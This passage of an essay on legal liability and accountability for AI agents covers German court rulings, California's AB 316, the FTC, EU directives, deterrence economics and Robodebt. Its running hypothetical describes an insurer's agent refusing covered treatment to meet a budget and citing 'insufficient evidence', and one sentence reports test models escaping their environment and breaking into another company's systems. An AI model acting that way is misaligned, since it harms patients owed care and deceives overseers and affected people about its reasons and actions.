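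The publishers won a preliminary injunction against most of the statements they challenged, backed by fines of up to €250,000 per violation or detention of members of Google's management. They did not get damages. German law does not require fault for this kind of injunction. Google argued that the text no longer appeared, but the court found that the system could produce it again and that Google had not made a binding promise to prevent this.

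The lack of a human author even counted against Google. LG München I gave Google's freedom of expression less weight because the overview did not express any person's convictions and was mainly a commercial activity.

The ruling is not final. The Star's *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable* (2026) quotes a company spokesperson saying that the case concerned "specific and narrow errors" and that Google planned to appeal. Four days after the Munich decision, a Berlin court rejected a perfume brand's complaint about AI Overviews that pointed users to cheaper imitations. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) describes the two courts' views as markedly different and supports Berlin's. SKW Schwarz's *When AI Answers Are No Longer Privileged* (2026) argues that the rulings need not conflict. That seems right, because the Berlin overviews largely repeated what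 the linked pages said, and the legal question there was whether Google had used the trademark in its own advertising.

Vetrugno reports that courts in Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm have taken a similar approach to the Munich court, and calls this convergence, but does not mention Berlin. The Hamm case is likely to matter more than Google's appeal because it can go to Germany's Federal Court of Justice. German procedure does not let disputes over preliminary injunctions, such as Google's, reach that court.

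Air Canada's chatbot and Google's AI Overviews only produced text, so neither is an AI agent in the sense used here. Google was both the developer and the deployer of AI Overviews, so the court did not have to decide whether the developer or the deployer was responsible.

### What California's AB 316 rules out

Under California's AB 316, in force since January 1, 2026, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff cannot claim as a defense that the AI "autonomously caused the harm" (enacted text reproduced in AGORA's *California AB 316*, 2025). The Assembly's final vote on the law was 78 to 0.

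California may not have needed the law. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316* (2025), prepared for a hearing that June, found no example of a defendant using the defense successfully. The only attempt it cited was Air Canada's. The University of San Diego (2025), in a letter supporting the bill, compared a company that blames its AI to the negligent owner of a dangerous dog who blames the dog. The letter also pointed out that AI has no bank account or liability insurance, so a victim who won a case against it would get nothing.

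Business groups objected that judges might read the bill as barring any evidence about how an AI system had behaved. The committee replied that defendants could still rebut each element of a claim. The legislature later wrote this into the law, so a defendant can raise any other affirmative defense, including evidence about causation or foreseeability, and can argue that another person or company was at fault.

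These surviving defenses could matter a lot in the insurer's case. The insurer cannot defend itself in a California court by saying that the agent refused the infusions on its own, but it can argue that the patient's illness would have worsened anyway. It can also argue that no reasonable insurer would have expected the agent to refuse treatment that the policy covered, although this is not very convincing from a company that gave the agent a tight budget. And it can blame the developer for selling an unsuitable product, while the developer blames the insurer for the budget, but a court can order either company to pay.

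Legislators may have hoped AB 316 would do more. The Assembly privacy committee quoted another committee's view that the bill would stop defendants from arguing that an AI system had acted unforeseeably, but the final text expressly allows evidence on foreseeability. The law also leaves the plaintiff's burden of proof unchanged. No published ruling appears to have applied it yet.

### The FTC's chair on tools and agents

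Andrew Ferguson, chair of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), has made a similar argument about consumer protection. At a Reuters event on September 25, 2026, he criticized companies for describing AI agents as if they were people. Zweifel-Keegan, in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, reports that Ferguson sees this language as an attempt to shield companies from liability for results they caused. Ferguson said that when someone tells a tool to do something and it does it, people do not ask what to do about the tool.

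Ferguson had been more protective of AI companies in 2024, when the FTC penalized Rytr, whose AI writing tool could generate fake consumer reviews. Ferguson, then a commissioner, dissented, arguing that the agency had to prove substantial injury that consumers could not avoid. Ferguson also thought that punishing a developer because customers might misuse a general-purpose tool would threaten innovation. The FTC vacated its order against Rytr in 2025 under Ferguson's leadership.

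The two positions are compatible, because Rytr's customers would have been the ones deceiving people, whereas the 2026 remarks were about harm a company causes through its own agent. Together they suggest that Ferguson would be stricter with deployers than with developers. The FTC has since opened an investigation into OpenAI and Anthropic, but it concerns agents that the companies were running themselves and that got outside their test environments. Ferguson thinks existing law is enough for now, but a chair's remarks at an event do not bind courts. Zweifel-Keegan also notes a law professor's testimony to the Senate that hacking laws are poorly suited to agents because those laws require intent.

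### Europe's two directives

In 2022, the European Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive to make negligence claims over AI easier. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. In some cases, courts would also have presumed that a defendant's fault had caused what the AI did. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Negligence claims against deployers therefore still depend on each country's own law.

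A new Product Liability Directive did pass, and member states must put it into national law by December 9, 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product and makes manufacturers strictly liable for defects. Courts can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if it refuses. They can also presume a defect if one seems likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. When deciding whether a product is defective, courts must consider the effects of any ability the product has to keep learning after release.

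The directive applies more to developers than to deployers. An insurer that bought its agent would usually not be liable under it unless the insurer had substantially modified the product. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), or damage to property or personal data. A patient whose illness worsened might have a claim against the developer, but one who paid for the infusions privately would have to rely on the insurance policy. The Munich publishers could not have used the directive.

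### Whether an AI agent is an agent in law

In law, an agent is normally a person who agrees to act for a principal, under the principal's control, and who owes the principal duties such as loyalty. An AI agent cannot agree to anything or owe anyone a duty, so the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American law, says that a computer program cannot be an agent. A deployer could therefore object that Schneier and Sanders are relying on two different meanings of "agent", and that the rules about principals and agents apply to AI only by analogy.

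The objection is correct but doesn't help the deployer much. If the software is not the company's legal agent, it is a tool the company uses, and what it does is the company's own act. The tribunal in *Moffatt* didn't need agency law to hold Air Canada liable for part of its website, and the Munich court didn't need it to treat the overview as Google's own statement. Ayres and Balkin use agency only as a comparison, and insist that the people and organizations behind an AI program are the responsible parties.

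But treating an AI agent as a tool can make it harder for victims to win compensation. An insurer can be vicariously liable when its clerk carelessly loses a medical report, even if the insurer did nothing wrong itself. If an AI agent loses the report, there is no careless employee for the insurer to answer for, so the patient may have to prove that the insurer was careless in choosing or supervising the software. An insurer with good testing records might win that case. It would then have reduced its liability by replacing the clerk, which is what Ayres and Balkin want to prevent. Courts could prevent this by extending vicarious liability to AI agents, but deployers might then try a defense that employers already use, that the wrongdoer was acting outside the job.

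An insurer has to pay a patient's valid claims whichever label a court chooses. The choice matters more to people who have no contract with the deployer and cannot show that it was careless, such as a pedestrian hit by a delivery robot that its operator had tested well.

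## The case that paying damages is not the same as answering

A pedestrian hit by a well-tested robot may get nothing, which is a good reason to make deployers pay more often. Huberman (2021) warns in *A Theory of Vicarious Liability for Autonomous-Machine-Caused Harm* that otherwise the costs of such accidents will fall on faultless victims. But Air Canada paid Jake Moffatt and never explained why its chatbot was wrong. The case against relying on liability is that a deployer that can pay and carry on may come to treat harm as a business expense, and the people it harms still have nobody who must justify the decision to them.

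### When it pays to refuse a valid claim

In the usual economic model of deterrence, a firm compares what it gains from a harmful act with the amount it might have to pay, multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. If the gain is larger, a firm that cares only about money goes ahead.

Suppose the health insurer's agent wrongly refuses a treatment that costs $6,000. The patient's illness gets worse and they miss months of work, so the refusal does $40,000 of harm. One patient in 20 sues successfully and recovers $50,000. Over 1,000 such refusals, the insurer does $40 million of harm. It saves $6 million and pays 50 patients a total of $2.5 million, so it comes out $3.5 million ahead, an average of $3,500 per refusal. The 50 patients recover more than they lost, before legal fees, and the other 950 get nothing.

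An award of more than $120,000 would make this refusal unprofitable. But if the treatment cost $30,000 and the harm was the same, the insurer would again gain by refusing. To make the expected cost equal the harm, the award must equal the harm divided by the chance of paying, which is $40,000 divided by 0.05, or $800,000.

Getting this figure right spares everyone outside the insurer from having to work out how it should supervise its agent. The law professor Gabriel Weil makes a similar argument about developers in *Your AI Breaks It?*. Weil wants AI companies to pay for the harm they cause even if they followed best practice. He argues that they understand their systems better than any regulator does, and that having to pay would make them treat the risks as threats to their profits.

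Actual awards can be far too small to deter a firm. In the United States, ERISA, a federal law on employee benefits, covers most people who get health insurance through a private employer. The Supreme Court held in *Aetna Health v. Davila* (2004) that ERISA blocks state-law claims for harm caused by such a plan's refusal to cover treatment. Patients can generally recover only the benefit itself and sometimes their legal fees. If an insurer refuses a $6,000 treatment and has a 5% chance of having to pay for it later, it can expect to pay $300 on average. Even if every patient sued and won, the insurer would pay little more than it already owed.

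An award of $800,000 would fix the incentive, but the patient might still never learn that a budget target led to the letter about insufficient evidence. The award could even make an explanation less likely, because a claims director who tells one patient about the budget gives evidence to hundreds of others, each with a possible claim for $800,000. The insurer's lawyers would presumably advise the director to say as little as possible.

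### Prices and sanctions

In "Prices and Sanctions" (1984), the Berkeley law professor Robert Cooter distinguished two kinds of legal payment. According to the summary in the Cato Institute's *Planning Their Way to Poverty*, a price is money that officials charge for doing what is permitted, and a sanction is a penalty for doing what is forbidden. A charge for driving into a city center is a price, and drivers who pay it have done nothing wrong. A fine for drunk driving is a sanction, and paying it does not give the driver the right to do it again.

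People respond differently to prices and sanctions. When an activity has a price, doing a bit more of it costs a bit more money, so people adjust how much they do whenever the price changes. A sanction imposes a penalty as soon as someone crosses the line into forbidden conduct, and the penalty is usually more than enough to deter most people. Moving the line therefore changes their behavior more than a moderate change in the penalty does.

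Cooter also proposed that officials use sanctions when they know how people ought to behave but cannot easily measure the harm in each case, and prices when they can measure the harm but do not know how much of the activity is best. By that rule, an insurer that refuses valid claims should face a sanction, because the policy already sets out what the insurer must pay for, and the harm from months of worse illness is hard to measure.

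De Geest (2014) draws the distinction slightly differently in *Irredeemable Acts, Rent Seeking, and the Limits of the Legal System*, where prices suit activities whose best level is above zero and sanctions suit those whose best level is zero, such as violence. De Geest complains that Cooter never explained how to tell which group an act belongs to, and that lawmakers often fail to separate them. The two are easy to confuse in the insurer's case. It should refuse invalid claims, and even careful reviewers will sometimes refuse a valid one by mistake, but the best level of refusing valid claims to meet a budget is zero.

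Even at $800,000, the insurer in the example can still treat the damages as a price. If the treatment cost $50,000 instead of $6,000, the insurer would save $10,000 on average by refusing it. An economist might accept that result, since the treatment costs more than the harm it prevents, but the patient paid premiums for a promise, and the insurer would break it whenever that was cheaper.

Cooter's test for telling a price from a sanction raises a problem for anyone who wants strict liability for AI agents. A price depends on how much harm someone did, not on their state of mind, while a sanction usually depends on what they knew or intended. Strict liability is therefore a price, and negligence is a sanction. Strict liability appeals to people worried about AI agents because victims would not have to prove what anybody at the company knew or how careful it was. But those facts are much of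 what an honest explanation would contain. A court applying strict liability could order the insurer to pay without asking whether the claims director realized what effect the budget was having.

### The day-care fines

The best-known evidence that a penalty can turn into a price comes from day-care centers in Haifa, Israel. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, studied ten private centers for 20 weeks in 1998. The centers closed at 4 p.m., and a teacher had to stay with any child whose parents were late. The contract specified no consequence for lateness. After counting late arrivals for four weeks, the researchers had six randomly chosen centers introduce a fine of 10 shekels per child (a little under $3) for parents more than ten minutes late. The monthly fee was 1,400 shekels. The centers removed the fine at the start of week 17.

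Before the fine, each of the six centers averaged 8 late arrivals a week. The average rose to about 16 while the fine applied, and to about 19 in the four weeks after it ended. At the four centers that never had a fine, the average went from 10 to about 8.

Gneezy and Rustichini offer two explanations and say they cannot distinguish between them with their data. The first is that the fine gave parents information. Before it, they could not rule out a drastic response, such as a center expelling a child whose parents were often late. Once a center posted a fine of 10 shekels, they concluded that it would do nothing worse. The second is that the fine changed what lateness meant. Parents who had felt they were taking advantage of a generous teacher now felt they were buying extra child care, and they still felt this after the fine was removed. In a related experiment, the researchers gave people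 50 questions from an IQ test. Those promised a tenth of a shekel per correct answer did worse than those who were told nothing about payment for correct answers.

Either explanation could apply to the insurer. Before anyone sues over its agent, its managers may fear that a regulator will take away the company's license. If the first case ends in a modest payment, they learn that they had little to fear. Employees who would have been ashamed to refuse a valid claim may feel less ashamed once the company has set money aside for lawsuits.

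The game theorist Ariel Rubinstein, whom Econlib quoted in 2005, raised serious doubts about the study. He complained that nobody had checked the accuracy of the research assistants' records and that he did not have permission to talk to the teachers. Gneezy and Rustichini responded by running the study again. In *The Second Day-Care Center Study* (2005), they recorded each family separately and got the managers' permission for Rubinstein to call them. Late arrivals again rose with the fine and stayed up afterwards, and the increase was largest among families who had already been late most often. But when other researchers later asked people about a similar situation in online surveys, they said that a fine would make them come late less often and that they would go back to their old habits when it ended. People may not do what they say in a survey, so these answers do not refute the field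 studies, but they make it harder to treat the Haifa result as a general rule.

The day-care study is not a reliable guide to companies in any case. Gneezy and Rustichini accept that a large enough fine would have deterred late parents. The centers caught every late parent, whereas 95% of the insurer's victims recover nothing. Parents also had a personal relationship with the teacher that the fine could spoil. An insurer that ran the sums above was never holding back out of consideration for its patients, so it treats damages as a price from the start.

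### A victim's power to demand an answer

The legal scholars John Goldberg and Benjamin Zipursky object to theories that treat tort law as a tool for deterrence. If lawsuits were meant to charge firms for the harm they do, they argue, it would be odd to rely on victims, many of whom never sue. In their own civil recourse theory, a tort suit is above all a way for someone who has been wronged to hold the wrongdoer to account.

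According to Oberdiek's (2020) review of Goldberg and Zipursky's *Recognizing Wrongs*, many earlier scholars argued that a person who wrongs someone immediately owes them compensation, and that courts merely enforce the debt. Goldberg and Zipursky think the wrong instead gives the victim the power to bring the defendant to court to answer for it. Drawing on John Locke, they argue that people who accept a state's authority give up taking revenge or seizing compensation for themselves, and could not reasonably agree to this if the state offered them no other way to respond.

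On this view, redress includes injunctions and punitive damages as well as compensatory damages. Courts usually award compensation that is fair and reasonable, since money often cannot restore what the victim lost. If a court ordered the insurer to pay a patient $40,000, it would be upholding the patient's complaint against the insurer. If a charity paid the same sum, the patient would be equally well off, but nobody would have accepted or established that the insurer did wrong.

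This is the most serious objection to the claim that liability only puts a price on harm, but it has limits that matter for AI agents. Goldberg and Zipursky, as quoted in FSU Law Review's *Volume 39, Number 1*, write that the authority to hold a wrongdoer accountable belongs to people who can prove a wrong the legal system recognizes. People have no such authority if an agent harms them in a way that the law does not yet count as a wrong. They also concede that their theory probably cannot explain the few forms of strict liability that apply even when the defendant has broken no legal standard. If lawmakers added more liability of that kind for AI agents, more victims would get paid, but fewer of those payments would follow a finding that anybody had wronged them.

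A company can also be taken to court without having to explain what it did. It can deny everything, leave the case undefended and pay whatever the court awards, or offer the victim money to drop the case.

### Settling without an admission

In a settlement, the claimant gives up the lawsuit in return for a payment or some other benefit. The agreement commonly states that the defendant admits no liability and often forbids the claimant from discussing the terms. Many claimants are happy to sign. A patient who needs treatment now may sensibly prefer $30,000 this month to a chance of $50,000 in three years.

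The settlement ends the lawsuit without the insurer admitting anything that other patients could use against it. If the terms are secret, those patients may not learn that anybody was paid. Both help keep the insurer's chance of paying at 5%. The lawsuit over Sewell Setzer's death also ended in a settlement.

Public agencies also accept such terms. In 2011 the US Securities and Exchange Commission agreed to let Citigroup pay $285 million over a mortgage investment it had sold, without admitting or denying the agency's allegations. Judge Jed Rakoff refused to approve the deal, partly because it gave the court no proven or admitted facts to judge it by. An appeals court overruled Rakoff in 2014 and held that a judge should not require an admission before approving a settlement like this. The ruling was reasonable as a way to get cases finished, since an agency that insisted on admissions would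 have to take far more of them to trial. But the public did not learn from the settlement whether the allegations were true.

### When the deployer cannot pay, or somebody else does

The deterrence calculation assumes that the firm can pay damages. Suppose a company with $5 million in assets runs an agent that orders drugs for hospitals, with a 1% chance of an error that does $100 million of harm. The expected harm is $1 million, but the company can lose only its $5 million, so its expected cost is $50,000. It would not spend $200,000 on a safeguard that removed the risk, although society would gain a net $800,000. Legal scholars call a defendant judgment-proof when it cannot pay what a court orders, and a large firm can create such a defendant by putting its riskiest agents in a subsidiary with few assets.

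Weil points out that a big enough disaster would leave even the richest AI companies unable to pay for the harm. An AI system that killed a million people would bankrupt its developer and exhaust any plausible insurance, so the developer has no financial reason to care whether the toll would be one million or two. Weil's remedy is to award punitive damages after smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse, such as an AI system manipulating people into joining a risky drug trial against the wishes of the company running the system. The court would make the company pay for the catastrophe it risked as well as for the harm it did. The remedy works only if there are enough of these near misses. Weil estimates that with 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, punitive damages can cover harms up to 1,000 times what is insurable, but with only ten the incentive is probably too weak.

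Insurance can pay victims even if the deployer is short of money, but it also moves the cost away from whoever did wrong. *In Defense of a Liberal Justice Theory of Torts* reports this as a standard objection to seeing tort law as a way of righting private wrongs, since those at fault often escape punishment by passing their losses to an insurance company. Insurers may make up for this by charging careless deployers more. They may also ask how an agent works and who checks it, but victims do not see the deployer's answers.

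Clifford Chance's *Who's Responsible for Agentic AI?*, which the law firm wrote with SoftBank's chief legal officer, proposes requiring deployers of high-risk AI to buy insurance or pay into a common fund. Victims would get compensation without proving fault, much as accident victims do in New Zealand. If a deployer had followed approved practices, nobody would need to establish who was to blame. Victims would probably be paid much sooner than if they went to court, but the scheme would completely separate compensation from answering for the harm unless lawmakers gave someone else the job of investigating.

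Some liability insurers have recently moved the other way, toward excluding AI from their policies. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, wrote optional exclusions for generative AI that insurers could add to general liability policies from January 2026. W. R. Berkley drafted a much broader exclusion for its policies on directors' liability and professional errors, ruling out claims over almost any use of AI. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that Berkley, AIG and Great American had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI risks, although AIG said it had no plans to do so. Meanwhile, other insurers were selling policies specifically for AI failures.

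When an existing insurance policy doesn't mention AI, it may be unclear whether the policy covers what an agent does. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their test environment and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. In *When AI Becomes the Threat Actor* (2026), Clyde & Co expects legal responsibility for such incidents to stay with the organizations that develop, deploy or control the models, but considers it an open question whether cyber insurers will treat the incidents like ordinary intrusions.

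A deployer without insurance has to pay for its agent's mistakes itself. This should make a rich deployer more careful, but a small one may go bankrupt and leave its victims unpaid.

### What Robodebt's settlements left out

In Australia's Robodebt scheme, payment and explanation came separately. The software applied a fixed and rather crude formula, so it was not an AI agent, but it made decisions about several hundred thousand people with very little human checking. The government ended up paying many of them.

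Australians on welfare report their income every two weeks, and their benefits depend on what they earn in each fortnight. From 2015 the government compared these reports with annual income figures from the tax office. If the two did not match and the person did not supply payslips, the system divided the annual figure evenly across 26 fortnights. Someone who earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year and then lost their job would appear to have earned A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those in which they had correctly claimed benefits. The government then demanded the benefits back, and recipients had to prove that the demand was wrong, sometimes with payslips from years earlier.

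When Madeleine Masterton challenged a debt in court in 2019, the government cancelled it before a judge could rule on the scheme. It conceded the next case, brought by Deanna Amato, and in November 2019 it stopped relying on averaging alone. In 2020 it promised to refund A$721 million, and that November it settled a class action for a further A$112 million. By then it had accepted that averaging gave it no legal basis for the debts, but it settled without admitting that it owed anyone compensation. Justice Bernard Murphy approved the settlement in June 2021 and called the affair a "shameful chapter". Yet he saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful, and thought a blunder more likely than a conspiracy.

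A Royal Commission set up by a new government in August 2022 established much more. It could compel officials and former ministers to testify in public and hand over documents. It found that lawyers at the social services department had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging did not fit the law. The 2015 cabinet proposal left out this warning. In 2018 an outside law firm's draft advice was also unfavorable, and the department never asked for a final version. The Commission's report, published in July 2023, called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It found that Scott Morrison, the responsible minister in 2015 and later prime minister, had allowed the cabinet to be misled. Morrison rejected the finding.

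The original settlement cost taxpayers A$112 million but produced no account of who knew what. The Commission later produced one, which helped victims get more. The claimants' lawyers used the new evidence to challenge the settlement, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million, about four times the first amount and also from taxpayers.

The lawsuits did achieve something. Amato's case helped end the scheme almost three years before the Commission was set up, and there might never have been a Commission if the government had won the 2022 election. Governments can hold inquiries into companies too, as Australia did with its banks and insurers in 2018, but few wrongful refusals will lead to one.

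### What a lawsuit can force into the open

A defender of liability can reply that a lawsuit can make a firm explain itself before it pays any damages. In American courts especially, each side can demand the other's documents and question its witnesses under oath, a process called discovery. The patient's lawyer could ask for the insurer's instructions to its agent, the monthly cost reports and any emails about refusals. The lawyer could also make the claims director explain them, and a director who lied would risk prosecution.

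Dominion's lawsuit against Fox News, for example, is why outsiders know as much as they do about how the network came to broadcast false stories about Dominion's voting machines. Internal messages that became public in early 2023 showed hosts and executives privately dismissing claims that the network was airing, and its chairman, Rupert Murdoch, admitted under oath that some hosts had endorsed those claims. No regulator or newspaper had found out nearly as much.

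Courts can also use money to condemn. *Punitive Damages, Social Norms, and Economic Analysis* (Cooter 1999) describes punishment as one way courts express anger and indignation. Punitive damages typically depend on how badly the defendant behaved, so by Cooter's earlier test they are a sanction. In *State Farm v. Campbell*, the leading American case on the size of punitive damages, an insurer had refused to settle a claim against a customer within the policy's limit and had taken the case to trial, where the customer lost. The customer then sued the insurer and presented evidence of a national scheme to meet the company's financial goals by capping what it paid on claims. A jury awarded $145 million in punitive damages.

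The Supreme Court overturned that award in 2003 because it was 145 times the compensation. The court said that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. That rules out $800,000 for a patient who suffered $40,000 of harm. But punitive damages of nine times the compensation would still bring the total to $400,000. The insurer's expected cost would then be $20,000, more than the $6,000 it saves by refusing the treatment. Class actions can also make refusal unprofitable, by raising the chance that the insurer has to pay. If all 1,000 patients each recovered $40,000 in one suit, the insurer would pay for the full harm without any punitive damages.

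A court can also order a deployer to change what it does, as the Munich court did when it prohibited Google from repeating false statements about two publishers. Similarly, a court might order the insurer to have a doctor review refusals before sending the letters, which would help future patients who never sue.

Liability does more than put a price on harm, because a lawsuit that goes far enough can force a company to answer more thoroughly than it would in almost any other setting. But the defendant can usually pay to end the suit. Fox settled with Dominion for $787.5 million just before the trial began, so its executives and hosts never testified before the jury. Fox acknowledged that the court had found certain claims about Dominion to be false, but it did not have to apologize on air. Dominion made so much public before the settlement because it was a company with a claim worth hundreds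 of millions of dollars and could afford two years of litigation.

A patient with a $40,000 claim is in a much weaker position. Going through an insurer's records can cost more than that, so few lawyers will take the case on its own, and many American consumer contracts require private arbitration and rule out class actions. If a lawyer does take it, the insurer can make a generous offer the day before the claims director is due to testify. The lawyer, who may be working for a share of the payment, will probably advise the patient to accept. Even if the patient refuses, discovery can produce only the records the insurer kept.

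## The case that agents can spare people unfair blame and leave better records

An insurer that uses an AI agent could have much better records than one that employs claims clerks. Software can save every step the agent takes, while a clerk may not remember a refusal from last October. Delegating decisions to agents could therefore make an organization easier to question. Some philosophers also see a benefit in having no person to blame when a decision goes wrong, the possibility that worries critics most.

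### Choices with no right answer

In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, Danaher (2022) argues that society should sometimes leave a responsibility gap open. The argument is about tragic choices, in which someone has two obligations and cannot meet both. For example, a doctor may have time to save only one of two patients, aged 50 and 80. The doctor can estimate which patient would gain more years of healthy life, but the estimate does not cancel the obligation to the other patient.

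Danaher takes the explanation from the philosopher Bernard Williams. Someone who believes they married on a Friday drops that belief when they learn the date was a Saturday. But someone who wants to spend the summer in both Aruba and New York, and picks Aruba, may still regret missing New York. Williams thought moral conflicts were like conflicts between desires, so the doctor may feel regret even after making the best available choice.

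People cope with such choices by denying that there was a conflict, by accepting responsibility, or by getting someone else to decide. Danaher finds drawbacks in all three. Denial hides the truth, and people who accept responsibility may face harsh blame for a choice that had no right answer. Delegation often works well, as when two farmers who cannot agree how to divide a field go to an arbitrator. But it can also move the distress to someone else. Facebook's content moderators look at traumatic material so that other people don't have to, and the job harms some of them.

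If Danaher is right that present-day AI systems feel no distress, a machine could take over the choice without suffering. But the relief is complete only if people do not then blame whoever chose the machine, which is why Danaher wants to leave the responsibility gap open.

The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci objects that nobody can get rid of responsibility this way. If a hospital's managers would be responsible for dividing up its budget themselves, it is hard to see why they should be less responsible for having a machine do it. Danaher replies that a decision to delegate can be blameless even when the choice itself could not be, and that people should not blame anyone for tragic choices in the first place. This reply is fairly convincing about blame but less so about explanation, because the managers still decided what the machine should count as a benefit, and a patient who loses out can reasonably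 ask them why.

Another objection is that a lottery would do the same job. Danaher accepts that lotteries suit some cases but thinks a hospital system dividing money among many treatments needs something that can weigh the competing claims. One advantage of a lottery is that the hospital can explain it to the losers in one sentence.

Danaher limits the argument to choices that really are tragic, and to systems that are reliable and take the competing values into account. The insurer's refusal of infusions wasn't a tragic choice, because the policy covered them and the insurer simply wanted to avoid the cost. Danaher expects some organizations to pretend that such choices are tragic, and wants them to discuss openly whether a choice is tragic before they delegate it. Somebody would then have to justify the decision to use the machine, so even Danaher's proposal requires some answerability.

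### Sparing people from doing wrong

In *The value of responsibility gaps in algorithmic decision-making*, Munch, Mainz and Bjerring (2023) extend the defense to ordinary mistakes. They imagine a government choosing between human caseworkers and an AI system to decide who gets a welfare benefit. Both would wrongly refuse the same number of people, but with caseworkers, each wrongful refusal also makes a caseworker responsible for a wrong, which is bad for that caseworker.

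One obvious harm is that the caseworker may feel guilty or lose their job. The paper also makes the more controversial claim that doing wrong makes a person's life go worse even if it has no further consequences. It supports this with the example of a parent whose daughter, Anna, is in the hospital after a fight with another woman. One of them attacked and the other defended herself, but nobody will ever find out who the attacker was. The parent should still hope, for Anna's sake, that it wasn't Anna.

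If that is right, the government has a pro tanto reason to use the AI system, meaning one that other reasons can outweigh. Unlike Danaher's argument, this one does not depend on dilemmas or distress, so it would apply even to a racist recruiter who enjoys rejecting Black applicants.

One objection is that automation also takes away people's chances to do right. Munch and colleagues answer with an example. Suppose being responsible for a correct decision is worth 10 points and being responsible for a wrong one costs 10. Caseworkers who get only four decisions in ten right average −2 points per decision, while the AI system scores zero because nobody is responsible. But caseworkers who get nine in ten right average +8. The AI system's zero would beat that only if being responsible for a wrong decision were more than nine times as bad as being responsible for a right one is good. Munch and colleagues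 argue that doing wrong counts for more than doing right, but they don't say how much more.

Munch and colleagues assume that responsibility gaps exist, and accept that governments may still have good reason to avoid them. In a footnote, they list four reasons why people need to know who was responsible for a mistake: to decide whom to punish, to prevent the next mistake, to give the victim redress and to explain to the victim what went wrong. Their argument is strongest against the first reason, but a refused applicant probably cares more about the other three.

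### Why Davies defends some accountability sinks

Dan Davies, who coined the term "accountability sink", set out to write a book about how terrible these arrangements were. In an interview published as Salon's *Why the world stopped making sense* (2025), Davies describes having "an attack of intellectual honesty" after about a year and realizing that nobody could run a modern economy if an individual had to make, and personally answer for, every decision. People would not always want that either. A defendant is better off with a judge who follows written rules than with one who follows personal prejudices.

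Davies distinguishes good sinks from bad ones more clearly in *Balancing control and chaos, with Dan Davies*, a conversation with the podcast host Patrick McKenzie. According to McKenzie, a sink has two parts: a standard process that makes a decision so that no individual has to, often for good reasons such as consistency, and an arrangement that prevents anyone from appealing the result. The process can be useful without the block on appeals. It can also be kinder to staff, since according to Davies, having to answer for things they cannot change is a main cause of the kind of job stress that makes people ill.

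McKenzie describes an appeal route that failed. The US student financial aid system told applicants with a certain unusual problem to send an email, and about 70,000 messages sat for a year in an inbox that nobody was responsible for. By contrast, an office supplies retailer where McKenzie once worked gave all new employees the chief executive's phone number and told them that nobody had ever lost their job for calling it. Neither case involved AI, but an insurer could put an agent in charge of claims and still give patients and its own clerks a number like that.

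Insisting that a person be responsible for every decision can make matters worse. The software engineer Kyle Kingsbury, whom Willison (2026) quotes, expects companies to employ some people as "meat shields" to take the blame for AI systems they supervise. The patient could then complain to a named person, but that person would have no control over the budget.

Sparing a person from punishment sometimes produces a better explanation of what went wrong. In February 1991 an air traffic controller in Los Angeles, Robin Lee Wascher, cleared a jet to land on a runway where a smaller plane was waiting, and 35 people died. Wascher worked out what had happened, told a supervisor, and testified at public hearings months later. Nobody punished Wascher, and investigators looked at the broken radar and poor visibility that made such a mistake likely. *Accountability Sinks* argues that punishment would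 have made no one safer and would have discouraged other controllers from taking responsibility.

### What the victim still needs

Wascher escaped punishment but still gave a full account. Delegating a decision to a machine could spare the decision-maker both the punishment and the need to explain, leaving the victim with nobody to address. Danaher suggests social insurance funds that would pay people harmed by a delegated tragic choice without holding any individual liable. But a patient who gets money from a fund may know as little about the decision as Jake Moffatt knew about Air Canada's chatbot.

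The patient may also want somebody to resent. Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, argue that a key disagreement in this debate is how much reactive attitudes matter, such as the resentment people feel towards someone who has wronged them. On one view, a person who has nobody to resent has lost something important. But Davies, in a passage quoted in the review *The Unaccountability Machine, by Dan Davies* (2024), suggests that people might be less furious about the loss of personal responsibility if they could get through to the system, because people who feel listened to are generally less angry.

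Either way, the patient can get an answer without ruining a claims clerk. The insurer could protect the clerk from blame, pay for the infusions and send the claims director to explain the budget. Danaher's article tends to focus more on moral responsibility than on legal liability, according to Jotwell's review, so accepting its argument does not mean excusing the organization. These defenses give good reasons to blame individuals less, but they don't justify an insurer keeping the budget secret from the patient.

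### What a log contains

A good log of the October refusal would include the patient's file as the agent received it, the insurer's instructions and the agent's permissions. It would also show the model version, the documents the agent opened and what the agent wrote to the patient. An investigator could then check whether the agent had read the doctor's letter before reporting insufficient evidence. The investigator would also find the budget in the instructions and no sign that a person had approved the refusal.

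With a log this complete, the insurer can rerun the decision. It would have to do so many times, because models do not always give the same answer twice. If the agent refused the infusions in 40 of 50 runs with the budget in its instructions, and in 3 of 50 without it, that would be strong evidence that the budget caused the refusal. Nobody can test a clerk this way, because the clerk would remember the case and know that somebody was checking. But the insurer needs the same version of the model, which the developer may have withdrawn, and the log, which the insurer may not keep unless the law requires it.

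Corrections can also reach everyone at once. After finding the problem, the insurer could change the instructions that evening, rerun every refusal since the budget began and pay patients who never appealed. An insurer with 300 clerks would have to retrain them and have people reread the files. But a bad instruction also reaches everyone at once, whereas some clerks might have ignored it.

Danaher discusses a related argument by Kleinberg and colleagues that algorithms force organizations to be honest about compromises. In 2016 ProPublica reported that a risk score used in American courts wrongly labeled Black defendants as high-risk more often than white ones. Researchers then showed that no score could satisfy every reasonable definition of fairness at once, so someone who builds a score has to choose between them. Judges make these compromises too, but in their heads, where few people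 question them.

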